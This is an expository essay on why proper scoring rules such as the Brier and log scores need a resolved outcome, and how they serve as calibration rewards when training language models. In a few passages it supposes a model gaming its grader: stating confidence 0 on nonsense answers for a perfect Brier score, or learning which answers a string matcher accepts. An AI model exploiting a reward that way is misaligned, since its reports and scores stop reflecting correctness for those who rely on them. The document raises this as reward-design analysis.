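# Why proper scoring rules need a resolved truth value to score anything

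## What a scoring rule takes in and what it returns

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability. Someone states how likely a claim is to be true, someone records whether it was true, and the formula combines the two into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check rain forecasts, economists use them to find out what people believe, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants. More recently, AI researchers have begun to train language models with them. The model outputs an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and its reward depends on that probability and on whether the answer was right.

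A scoring rule yields no number until somebody supplies a result, so a model trained on its scores is trained against a record of which claims counted as true. Arguably, the training signal then contains a notion of true and false. Whether the trained model also contains one is a separate question, and conflating the two would overstate the argument.

Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Tuesday. The *claim* is "it will rain on Tuesday", and the *report*, q, is 0.8. On Tuesday night somebody records the *outcome*, a, as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between report and outcome, (q − a)², which is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rained and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if it rained and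 −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if it did not.

Both numbers are losses, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that some authors write scores as rewards to maximise and others as penalties to minimise. From here on, "score" means a loss, and "reward" means a loss with its sign reversed.

Neither formula includes the forecaster's *belief*, p. A forecaster who privately thinks rain is 60% likely can still say 80%, and the Brier score will be 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, regardless of that belief. Most of the theory of scoring rules deals with this difference between what forecasters believe and what they report.

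### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who reports exactly what she believes can expect a score at least as good as any other report would bring. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line to show. A forecaster with belief p expects the outcome 1 with probability p and the outcome 0 with probability 1 − p, so the loss she expects from reporting q is

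p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is a square and is zero only when q = p. If the belief is 0.8, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and every other report has a higher one. The log score behaves the same way, though it penalizes certainty much more heavily. The averages in the table are what a forecaster with a belief of 0.8 would expect.

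| Report | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Average Brier loss | Log loss if true | Log loss if false | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

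Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss is the distance between report and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a loss of 0.32 from reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 from reporting 1, so she does better by exaggerating. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. If the loss is 0 when the side she reported as likelier wins and 1 when it loses, then reports of 0.51, 0.8 and 1 all have the same expected loss, and she has no incentive to report her actual belief over the other two.

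Propriety also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average score, but people often care about something else. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the football prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at York runs. To protect his lead with a few games left in the first tournament, MacKay entered more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. The scoring rule was proper, but the prize depended on rank, and rank is not a linear function of the score.

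### From rain forecasts to a general theory

The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", which meant choosing a forecast because it would score better, even if they thought a different one was right. His example used ten forecasts of rain or no rain. The rain column recorded a 1 for each day it rained and a 0 for each day it did not. His formula added up the squared errors for both columns, so its worst value was 2, and on a yes/no claim it gives double what people now call the Brier score. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten days, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

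*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency with which such claims come true. Dawid gives the usual definition by example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, 30% should occur in the long run. The lazy forecaster who said 30% on all ten of Brier's days would be perfectly calibrated over those days but would not have distinguished the rainy days from the dry ones. A proper score rewards both calibration and the ability to make that distinction, which is why the real forecasts did better. Calibration cannot be judged from the forecasts alone. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialise.

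The general idea of propriety developed over the next two decades. Waghmare and Ziegel credit its first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The word "proper" seems to date from 1968. The statistician Leonard Savage made the subject part of the foundations of probability in a 1971 paper on eliciting people's opinions. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper extended the theory to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity and remains the standard reference.

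The central theorem, which Gneiting and Raftery attribute to McCarthy and Savage, describes every proper rule through the loss that an honest forecaster expects at each belief p between 0 and 1. For the Brier score, this expected loss is p(1 − p), a curve that rises from zero at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to zero at p = 1. The tangent to the curve at p = 0.8 has a height of 0.04 at p = 1 and 0.64 at p = 0. These are the Brier losses for a report of 0.8 when the event happens and when it doesn't. Any other curve that bends downwards along its whole length gives a strictly proper rule in the same way. The log score, for example, comes from Shannon entropy.

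A scoring rule for yes/no claims assigns two losses to each report, one that applies if the claim is true and one that applies if it is false. The outcome determines which loss the forecaster receives.

Savage recognized that a scoring rule can't be applied if the outcome is never observed. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the last section of the 1971 paper, reprints the passage. A company asks a geologist how much oil a planned well would yield. If the company will drill whatever he answers, any proper rule can reward him. But if it will drill only if he is encouraging, a pessimistic answer means that no one learns whether he was right, so in Savage's words "the scoring-rule contract cannot be offered literally." He thought this problem was very common, since nobody finds out how an operation would have gone if the surgeon never operated, or how a rejected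 student would have done. The geologist may have a good opinion and state it honestly, but there is no observed outcome to use as the value of a.

### Scoring a language model

Researchers have to establish for themselves whether a language model's text is right, because there is no equivalent of a weather station to record the outcome. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a question for which the researchers already hold a reference answer. It writes out some reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence, say 0.8. The claim being scored is "this answer is correct", and the confidence is the report. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, compares the answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0. One of the paper's datasets, HotpotQA, has questions that require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Its grader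 is a program that checks whether the answer and the reference match exactly.

The arithmetic is then the same as for the rain. With the sign reversed, the Brier term of the reward is −0.04 if the grader accepts the answer and −0.64 if it does not. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries many responses, each response receives a reward, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the better-rewarded ones more likely. This training ordinarily uses a *correctness-only reward*, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. A *calibration reward* includes a scoring rule applied to the stated confidence, usually alongside the point for a correct answer.

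On Monday, Tuesday's rain has not happened yet, but by the time a model states its confidence, it has written its answer and the reference is on file, so the mark is already fixed. This affects what p can mean. Damani and colleagues concede in a footnote that the objective probability of a match is then either 0 or 1, and that any uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing power. Their definition of a proper rule also differs slightly from Gneiting and Raftery's older one, which takes p to be the forecaster's own best judgement. Damani and colleagues take it to be the true probability that the answer is marked 1.

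(q − p)² is smallest at q = p whatever p stands for, but the interpretation changes. If a grader accepts eight in ten of the answers that a model cannot tell apart, then 0.8 is the confidence with the lowest average loss on those answers, and training will tend to push the stated number towards it. This works without anyone establishing that the model believes anything. In Savage's theory, a forecaster already has an opinion, and the rule gives her a reason to disclose it. Training acts on the reported number itself, and it is an open question what develops inside the model to produce that number.

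### Truth value, verdict and internal representation

In the weather case, one letter, a, could stand for both the rain and the record of the rain, because a competent observer with a gauge seldom gets it wrong. With a language model, using one letter hides the difference between whether an answer is correct and how it was graded. Suppose a model is asked which American city hosted the 1904 Olympics and answers "St. Louis" with a confidence of 0.8. The reference answer is "Saint Louis". The model's answer is correct, so the *truth value* of the claim "this answer is correct" is true. But an exact matcher returns 0 because the two strings differ. This 0 is the *verdict*, the outcome that the grader supplies, whether or not it agrees with the truth value. The model incurs a loss of 0.64, when a correct verdict would have resulted in a loss of 0.04. A grader can also mark a wrong answer as correct,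 if the reference file contains a mistake and the model repeats it.

The formula uses the grader's verdict rather than the truth value, so the truth value affects training only to the extent that the verdicts match it. The same applies to calibration as researchers measure it in these experiments. A model whose answers pass the matcher 80% of the time when it says 80% is calibrated to the matcher, but it is calibrated to the truth only if the matcher's mistakes are few or happen to cancel out.

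A model's stated confidence is also distinct from what the model represents internally. Between reading a question and writing a word, the network computes many intermediate numbers, its *activations*. These may or may not contain something that tracks whether an answer is true, and the stated confidence doesn't settle which. A model could earn a respectable Brier score by learning that a string matcher accepts dates more often than names, even if nothing in its activations tracks truth. Its activations could also separate right answers from wrong ones quite well even though it gives 0.8 as its confidence in every answer.

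Researchers examine a model's activations by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. Damani and colleagues include one among their comparison methods. They train a model with the correctness-only reward, then fit a linear probe to its last layer to predict whether its answers are correct. The labels used to fit the probe are also the grader's verdicts. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about what the grader will accept, but we need a further reason to conclude that they carry information about truth.

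Two questions remain for the argument about true and false in the training signal. The first is whether a has to be the truth value of the claim or whether any source of ones and zeros will do, and what becomes of "report what you believe" if any source will. This question concerns the formula and the grader, and much of it can be answered mathematically. The second is whether a model trained on such scores acquires its own notion of true and false or only a good sense of what gets marked as true. No property of the Brier score can answer this, because the score doesn't take the model's internal representation as an input.

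## The formal argument that without an outcome there is no score

No scoring rule could reward Savage's geologist for his forecast about a well that nobody drilled. A short proof shows that a formula that uses only his answer, without the outcome, cannot reward honesty.

*The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the forecast-evaluation software package scoringrules, defines a scoring rule as a function of a forecast and an outcome. For a yes/no claim, we can write it as S(q, a), where q is the forecast and a is the outcome. Without a value for a, the function doesn't return a score.

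### A score computed from the report alone

Suppose the loss depends only on the report, so that S(q, a) = f(q). A forecaster with belief p loses f(q) if the claim is true and f(q) if it is false, so her expected loss is

p f(q) + (1 − p) f(q) = f(q).

The forecaster's belief no longer affects the expected score. If some report makes f smallest, it is the best report for everyone, whether they think the claim almost certain or almost impossible. Strict propriety would require f(0.8) < f(0.3) for a forecaster whose belief is 0.8 and f(0.3) < f(0.8) for one whose belief is 0.3, and no function satisfies both.

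A scoring rule that ignores the outcome is proper only if it gives every report the same loss. Propriety requires the loss f to satisfy f(p) ≤ f(q) for every pair of values p and q, so f must be constant. Such a rule is proper but not strictly proper.

Replacing the missing outcome with something unrelated to the claim doesn't help. If the second input is a coin toss, the forecaster's expected loss is the average of S(q, heads) and S(q, tails), which again depends only on q, so the same proof applies. The second input has to be something whose probability, as the forecaster sees it, changes with her belief about the claim. The outcome automatically meets this condition. Other inputs might meet it too, such as another well-informed person's report, and *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) builds scores from inputs of that kind. So the proof rules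 out scores that use only the forecaster's report, but it doesn't show that the other input must be the claim's truth value.

### Replacing the score with an expected score

To compute an expected score before the outcome is known, someone has to supply a probability. The expected Brier loss of a forecast q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which depends on p, the probability that a = 1, rather than on the outcome a itself.

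The only probability available is the report itself. Setting p equal to q reduces the expected loss to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at a report of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8, 0.0099 at 0.99 and zero at 1. A forecaster who privately believes 0.6 would lose 0.24 by reporting it and nothing by reporting either 1 or 0, so this score rewards certainty regardless of which outcome she thinks is more likely.

Every strictly proper rule has this problem. Its self-expected loss, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the *entropy* of the rule, is the downward-bending curve from McCarthy and Savage's theorem, so it is lowest at a report of 0, 1 or both. For the log score, it falls from 0.69 at a report of 0.5 to 0.50 at 0.8 and 0.06 at 0.99. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by exaggerating if the report is used in place of an outcome, even though the same rule rewards honesty when there is an outcome.

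Gneiting and Raftery use *sharpness* to mean how concentrated a forecast is, and note that it is a property of the forecasts only. In their view, a forecaster should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows. The self-expected score rewards sharpness without requiring calibration.

Adding the self-expected loss to a proper score can make the score improper. Gneiting and Raftery show this for a criterion for comparing statistical models that adds the forecast's own variance to its squared error. On a yes/no claim the variance is q(1 − q), and the sum (q − a)² + q(1 − q) equals 1 − q if the claim is true and q if it is false. This is the unsquared distance between report and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome is harmless, and Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules that differ by such a term as equivalent. This is why Damani and colleagues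 can add to their Brier term a point for a correct answer without changing which confidence is best for a given answer.

Rewarding certainty may still be useful. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for language models without reference answers. The reward favors low-entropy outputs, in which the model concentrates its probability on few possibilities, and the paper reports better reasoning as a result. A plausible explanation is that the model's most confident answers were already right more often than its others, and training made those answers more likely. But a confident mistake receives the same reward as an equally confident correct answer, so the reward does not discourage confidence in wrong answers. Measuring the improvement in reasoning still required someone to mark answers as right or wrong.

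The other way to compute the expectation is to use the true chance that the claim holds. The result would be smallest when the report equals that chance, as it should be, but nobody observes the chance. Meteorologists can estimate the chance of rain from how often it rained on similar days, but they get that frequency by counting outcomes.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once a language model has written its answer, the chance that it is correct is either 0 or 1. With p = 1 the expected loss becomes (q − 1)², and with p = 0 it becomes q². These are the ordinary Brier losses for a true and a false claim, so the expected score reduces to the score it was supposed to replace. One could instead use the share of correct answers over many attempts at the same question as p, but then somebody has to grade every attempt.

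### Which way the outcome moves the report

The slope of the Brier loss with respect to the report q, its *gradient*, is 2(q − a), where a is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. At a report of 0.8, the slope is −0.4 after an acceptance and +1.6 after a rejection. Each training step moves the report against the slope, so a step size of 0.1 raises it to 0.84 after an acceptance and lowers it to 0.64 after a rejection. For any report strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is negative when a is 1 and positive when a is 0, so the outcome alone determines whether confidence goes up or down, and the report affects only the size of the change.

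The slope of the self-expected loss is 1 − 2q, which does not depend on a. Gradient descent on this loss therefore raises a report of 0.8 and lowers a report of 0.4 after every question, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Reid and Williamson (2009) state in *Composite Binary Losses* that, for every proper rule whose losses vary smoothly with the report, the slope of the loss is (q − a) times a nonnegative weight w(q). They trace this general result to Shuford and colleagues. Choosing such a weight gives a proper rule. For example, a weight of 6q gives a loss of 1 − 3q² + 2q³ on a true claim and 2q³ on a false one.

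| Rule | Weight w(q) | Slope at a report of 0.8, outcome 1 | Slope at a report of 0.8, outcome 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Log score | 1/(q(1 − q)) | −1.25 | +5 |
| Rule with weight 6q | 6q | −0.96 | +3.84 |

At a report of 0.8, a rejection pushes four times as hard as an acceptance in every row, because the weight cancels and leaves a ratio of q to 1 − q. The pushes therefore balance when the grader accepts 80% of answers. If it accepts more, the average push is upwards.

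Damani and colleagues train separate confidence classifiers for comparison, and the optimizer can use the slope directly to train them. In their reinforcement learning, the language model writes its confidence as text, so the optimizer compares whole responses instead. Suppose three responses to a question give the same answer with confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the grader accepts the answer, the Brier terms of their rewards are −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01, and this part of the reward makes the 0.9 response more likely. If the grader rejects it, the terms are −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, and the 0.7 response becomes more likely. The ranking depends on the grader's verdict, so the optimizer can't rank the responses without one.

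### The distance from a report to an outcome

McCarthy and Savage's theorem also gives the outcome a place in the geometry. Turn the curve of honest expected losses upside down, so that it bends upwards, and call it G. For the Brier score, G(x) = x² − x. Now draw the tangent to G at the report q. The curve lies above this tangent everywhere else, and the *Bregman divergence* is the height of the gap between them at a point x:

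D(x, q) = G(x) − G(q) − G′(q)(x − q).

For the Brier score this simplifies to (x − q)². Setting x to 1 for a true claim or 0 for a false one gives the two Brier losses. The same formula gives the log score when G is x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Liu and Chen write every strictly proper score as an amount that depends only on the outcome, minus the divergence between the outcome and the report, which is the only part a forecaster can influence.

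A forecast on a yes/no claim can be pictured as a point on a line from 0 to 1, with the two possible outcomes at the ends. A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, so the possible forecasts fill a triangle, with one corner for certainty in each result. A forecaster who gives these results 50%, 30% and 20% is at one point inside the triangle. On Brier's original scale, her squared distance is 0.38 to the home-win corner, 0.78 to the draw corner and 0.98 to the away-win corner. Her score is the squared distance to the corner for the actual result, so she has no score until there is a result.

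A Bregman divergence is like a distance in some respects, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that it may change when you swap its two arguments. With the log score, the divergence is 0.69 for an outcome of 1 and a report of 0.5, but infinite if you swap the two numbers.

Honesty depends on the distance between the report q and p, which no grader can measure. For a single claim, a grader can measure only the distance between q and the claim's truth value, 0 or 1. Over many similar claims, outcomes let a grader estimate the distance from p, where p is now the frequency with which such claims come out true. The average Brier loss ranks reports exactly by that distance, because only the (q − p)² part of the average depends on the report.

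The theorem gives a second proof that a score computed from the report alone cannot be strictly proper. In Gneiting and Raftery's version for yes/no claims, the difference between the score for a true claim and the score for a false one equals the slope of G at the report. If the rule ignores the outcome, this difference is always zero, so G is flat, but strict propriety requires G to be strictly convex.

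This relation between score and slope allows at most one exception. A curve that bends upwards throughout has zero slope at one point at most, so a strictly proper rule has at most one report that scores the same whatever happens. For the Brier score, this report is 0.5, which always scores 0.25. Someone who reports 0.5 knows her score in advance, but not whether another report would have done better.

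### Calibration and unresolved claims

Measures of calibration need outcomes too. Damani and colleagues use the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model states 0.8 on a hundred answers and 0.6 on another hundred. If the grader accepts 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, the error is zero. If it accepts 60 of each, the error is 0.1, even though the model's stated confidences are the same. A calibration curve plots the share of correct answers against stated confidence, so without outcomes only the horizontal positions of its points are known.

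Calibration can be measured from a count of the accepted answers at each confidence level, without knowing which answers they were. The same counts would yield the average Brier score, but both measures still require someone to have counted the accepted answers.

A claim that nobody settles contributes nothing to the loss. If a forecaster makes a hundred forecasts and people resolve sixty of them, her score is the average over those sixty, and the other forty reports could be 0.01 or 0.99 without affecting it. In training, an unresolved claim doesn't change the model, so the model's output on that claim depends on its training on other claims. An administrator who enters 0 for every unresolved claim has resolved them all as false. Entering a fraction such as 0.5 would raise other questions.

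The outcome can come after the report. A forecaster responds to the loss she expects, so a score that arrives in ten years can still give her a reason to be honest if she expects to receive it and cares about it. If some claims go unresolved purely at random, her expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the honest report still minimizes it.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting if the truth of a claim affects its chance of being resolved. For example, a user who runs into a bug shows that the claim "this program contains a bug" is true, but if the program has none, people may never establish that. Suppose people resolve all such claims that are true and half of those that are false, and only resolved claims are scored. A forecaster who believes a claim with probability 0.8 and reports q then expects a loss of 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.1q². This is smallest when q is about 0.89, so she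 does best to overstate her belief, even though every score she receives is an ordinary Brier score with a correct outcome.

### Swapping true and false

None of these proofs used the fact that 1 stands for true. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 and replace every report q with 1 − q, the Brier score becomes ((1 − q) − (1 − a))², which equals (q − a)². For example, a report of 0.8 on a claim marked 1 and a report of 0.2 on a claim marked 0 both get a Brier score of 0.04. The log score is also unchanged by the swap.

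Suppose two clerks score the same forecasts. One records true claims as 1 and false ones as 0. The other reverses these codes and subtracts each reported probability from 1 before scoring it. Both get the same loss for every forecast, so nobody could tell from the losses which clerk used 1 to mean true.

Gneiting and Raftery call such rules symmetric and cite the statistician Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately. Reid and Williamson show that a proper rule is symmetric exactly when its weight is the same at q and 1 − q. The proper rule with weight 6q is therefore asymmetric. Under it, a report of 0.8 on a claim marked 1 loses 0.104, while a report of 0.2 on a claim marked 0 loses 0.016.

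An asymmetric formula distinguishes 1 from 0, but a person chose the weight, and a weight of 6(1 − q) gives the mirror image of the rule, which is also strictly proper. According to scoringrules, the weight sets the trade-off between forecasting too high and forecasting too low. It reflects which error the designer considers worse, and either label could still stand for true.

The variable doesn't have to relate to truth, either. If a is 1 whenever an answer has more than ten words, the proofs still hold, and the best report is the probability that the answer has more than ten words.

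A defender of the argument can correctly reply that any record of ones and zeros tracks the truth of some claim, because a is 1 exactly when the claim "the record shows 1" is true. This supports a weak version of the argument, since a strictly proper rule applied to such a record does elicit the probability of a claim and needs that claim's truth value to do so. But that claim is about the record. For the rule to elicit the probability that an answer is correct, somebody has to make sure that the record shows 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it isn't, because the formula doesn't ensure this.

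The symmetry matters in practice for language models because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose the weather. If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could answer every question with nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues raise this worry and deal with it by adding one point for a correct answer. If an answer has a chance p of being accepted and the model reports p, the expected total reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers that are more likely to be accepted earn more on average.

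The log score would not work in its place, because log losses can be too large for one point to offset. An answer with an even chance of being accepted would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero that nonsense would earn.

With the extra point in the reward, 1 and 0 are no longer interchangeable, because the model gains by producing answers that the grader marks 1. But the grader still determines what "correct" means. If it returned 1 for every answer of more than ten words, the same reward would favor answers above that length, with confidence calibrated to the probability that they exceeded it.

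## Whether the outcome must be exactly true or false

The Brier formula doesn't require the outcome to be 1 or 0. If somebody enters 0.7 for a, then (q − a)² is 0.01 for a report of 0.8 and zero for a report of 0.7. The log score needs a small change, because "the probability given to what happened" has no clear meaning when the outcome is 0.7. The usual extension weights the two possible log losses by the outcome:

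−a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q).

If a is 1 or 0, one term disappears and the original log score remains. Machine-learning engineers call this formula cross-entropy and a fractional outcome a *soft label*. Since both scores work with soft labels, anyone who argues that these scores build "true" and "false" into training has to explain where the restriction to two values comes from.

### The best report is the average outcome

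Suppose the outcome a can be any number from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who reports q expects a to be m on average. Her expected Brier loss is (q − m)² plus the variance of a. Her report doesn't affect the variance, so she does best to report m. The extended log loss is linear in a, so its expected value depends only on q and m, and it is also smallest at q = m.

The same holds for every strictly proper rule written as a Bregman divergence, because the average of D(a, q) equals D(m, q) plus a term that doesn't contain q. Waghmare and Ziegel connect the theory of scoring rules to a 2005 result by Banerjee and colleagues about Bregman losses and averages. If the outcome can only be 1 or 0, its average is the probability of a 1, so, as is familiar, the best report is the forecaster's belief.

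Engineers sometimes record the outcome as 0.9 for true and 0.1 for false, a technique known as label smoothing. The scoring rule still works, but a forecaster who gives a claim a 0.8 probability of being true now gets her best expected score by reporting 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 instead of 0.8.

### Three ways to get 0.7

Imagine three colour swatches and the claim "this swatch is red". The first is hidden in a closed box and is a random draw from a stock that is 70% plainly red and 30% plainly orange. The second is in full view but near the border between red and orange, and someone who thinks truth comes in degrees judges the claim to be 70% true. The third is also in full view, and 70% of judges call it red.

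For the swatch in the box, the label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the expected Brier loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

For the swatch that is 70% red, the label is always 0.7 and the loss is (q − 0.7)². The judges' verdicts can produce either formula, depending on whether the designer enters one randomly chosen judge's verdict or the average of all the verdicts.

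| Report | Average Brier loss, labels of 1 and 0 | Brier loss, label of 0.7 | Average Brier slope in both cases | Average log loss in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.01 | +0.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.6 | infinite |

The Brier losses differ by 0.21 in every row. Because this difference is constant, the average gradient is the same in both cases, and gradient descent pushes the report towards 0.7 in each. The average log losses are identical. A model that ends up reporting 0.7 may have learned a 70% chance of truth, a 70% degree of truth or a 70% rate of acceptance, and we can't tell which from the report or the average gradient.

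This equivalence holds only on average. Labels of 1 and 0 push a report of 0.8 in opposite directions, while a label of 0.7 always gives a slope of +0.2, so training on 1s and 0s is noisier. A model that sees the same claims many times may also memorize which ones are labeled 1 and report close to 1 for those, which it can't do if every label is 0.7.

The constant can also matter if the model chooses its own answers. Damani and colleagues' graders return only 1 or 0, but suppose a designer kept their reward, a − (q − a)², and allowed partial credit. If the model reported q = 0.7 for both answers, one certain to receive 0.7 credit would earn a reward of 0.7, while one with a 70% chance of full credit and a 30% chance of none would earn only 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average. Training would therefore favor the answer with certain partial credit. The difference disappears if the designer writes the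 Brier term as a weighted average of the losses for true and false, a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q², because both answers then earn 0.49 on average.

A forecaster can distinguish the cases if she can report more than one number. Suppose Ann is certain that the outcome will be exactly 0.7, while Ben thinks it will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Under the Brier score, both should report 0.7. The *continuous ranked probability score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the Brier score integrated over every possible threshold, evaluates a forecast distribution over all possible outcomes. If the outcome is 0.7, Ann loses nothing and Ben loses 0.21. If it is 1, Ann loses 0.30 and Ben loses 0.09.

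### Vague claims and failed presuppositions

Philosophers disagree about whether a borderline claim such as "this swatch is red" has a truth value. Timothy Williamson defends *epistemicism*, which holds that there is an exact boundary between red and not red, although we can't know where it is. The claim would then be true or false, but nobody could determine which value to record. Teller (2024), in *Williamson's Epistemicism and Properties Accounts of Predicates*, rejects Williamson's arguments for *bivalence*, the principle that every claim is either true or false. *Vague, so untrue* argues that a sentence needs a unique meaning to be true or false, and that vague words don't supply one. Other philosophers accept degrees of truth, so the natural value to record would be a fraction.

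A claim can also lack a clean truth value because it presupposes something false. "The king of France is bald" is an example, since France has no king. A grader might enter 0 because the claim isn't true, but the same reasoning would give 0 for "the king of France is not bald". A model trained on both labels would score best by reporting 0 for each claim, although the probabilities of a claim and its negation normally add up to 1.

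Discarding the sentence is another option. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, mentions a view on which every proposition is true or false, but sentences with failed reference express no proposition, so there is nothing to score when reference fails.

### What forecasting platforms record

Forecasting platforms regularly face outcomes that aren't clearly true or false, and they have written rules for them. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score with only two outcome values. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, "we code reality as either 0 (if the event did not happen) or 1". If a question depends on a condition that isn't met, the site voids it and doesn't score it. The site may also void a question if there is substantial controversy about what happened.

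Metaculus, which uses the log score, resolves a yes/no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. *Ambiguous* means that what happened is too unclear to settle the question, for example because news reports conflict. *Annulled* means that what happened is clear, but the question didn't provide for it or one of its key assumptions failed. For example, if a question asks what will happen if it doesn't rain today, and it rains, Metaculus annuls it. Metaculus doesn't score either kind of question. Until April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both.

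Metaculus can also annul a question if there is no clear way to resolve it as No. If such a question were scored only when the answer was Yes, forecasters would do best to report a probability of 1, even if they thought Yes unlikely.

Prediction markets have to settle bets, so they sometimes resolve a question to a fraction. Manifold, where people trade with play money, lets a market's creator resolve it to a percentage if the outcome lies between Yes and No, but recommends a full Yes or No unless there is a good reason not to. If a market resolves at 30%, a hundred Yes shares pay 30 units and a hundred No shares pay 70. Moderators can also cancel a market, which returns the traders' stakes. Polymarket's *Resolution* page describes a rare "Unknown/50-50" result for when neither outcome applies, in which case each share pays half a dollar.

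These policies affect which probability is best to report. Suppose the question is whether the incumbent will win a runoff election, and a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that he will win it, a 20% chance that he will lose it, and a 20% chance that no runoff will take place.

| Record if there is no runoff | Best report |
|---|---|
| No score | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

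If the platform doesn't score the question when there is no runoff, the best report is his chance of winning given a runoff, 0.6/0.8. In the other rows, the best report is the average outcome. The forecaster holds the same beliefs about the election in every row, and the scoring rule is always strictly proper, so we need to know the platform's policy to know what her report means.

Platforms also use fractions for unrelated reasons. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post by a Manifold user, suggests that if the event partly happened, the creator can decide that "this counts as 75% YES". A commenter on the post considers a market that depends on the opinion of a creator who has disappeared, and recommends resolving it to the probability that the creator would have chosen Yes. A recorded outcome of 75% could thus mean either that the event partly happened or that an absent creator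 was judged 75% likely to have chosen Yes.

### Accuracy and the choice of numbers

Philosophers have studied a similar problem that involves no graders or rewards. In papers from 1998 and 2009, James M. Joyce assesses degrees of belief by their distance from the truth values. He uses this to argue that our degrees of belief ought to satisfy the axioms of probability, a doctrine that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls *Probabilism*.

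Suppose someone has a belief of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. Her Brier losses for the two claims add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she moved both beliefs to 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way. Her original beliefs are *accuracy-dominated*, because another set of beliefs is closer to the truth in every possible case. Joyce's theorem generalizes this result to any set of beliefs that violates the probability axioms, given certain assumptions about how to measure distance from the truth.

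Williams (2013), in *A non-pragmatic dominance argument for conditionalization*, asks where the values 1 for true and 0 for false come from, since truth and falsity aren't themselves numbers. He answers that they are the degrees of belief that someone with full information should have. Such a person should be certain of a true claim and completely reject a false one. If there is a third status besides true and false, we have to decide how strongly this person should believe a claim with that status.

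Williams calls this number the status's *cognitive load*. He considers three loads for the third status. A load of 0 treats the claim as neither true nor false, a load of 1 as both, and a load of 1/2 as half-true. His example is a borderline red swatch called Patchy. With a load of 0, the perfectly accurate beliefs are 0 in "Patchy is red" and 0 in "Patchy is not red". With a load of 1/2, they are 0.5 in each. Joyce's original argument would rule out the pair of zeros, because two beliefs of 0.5 are closer to the truth whether Patchy is red or not. That objection fails if Patchy can also be borderline, with a load of 0.

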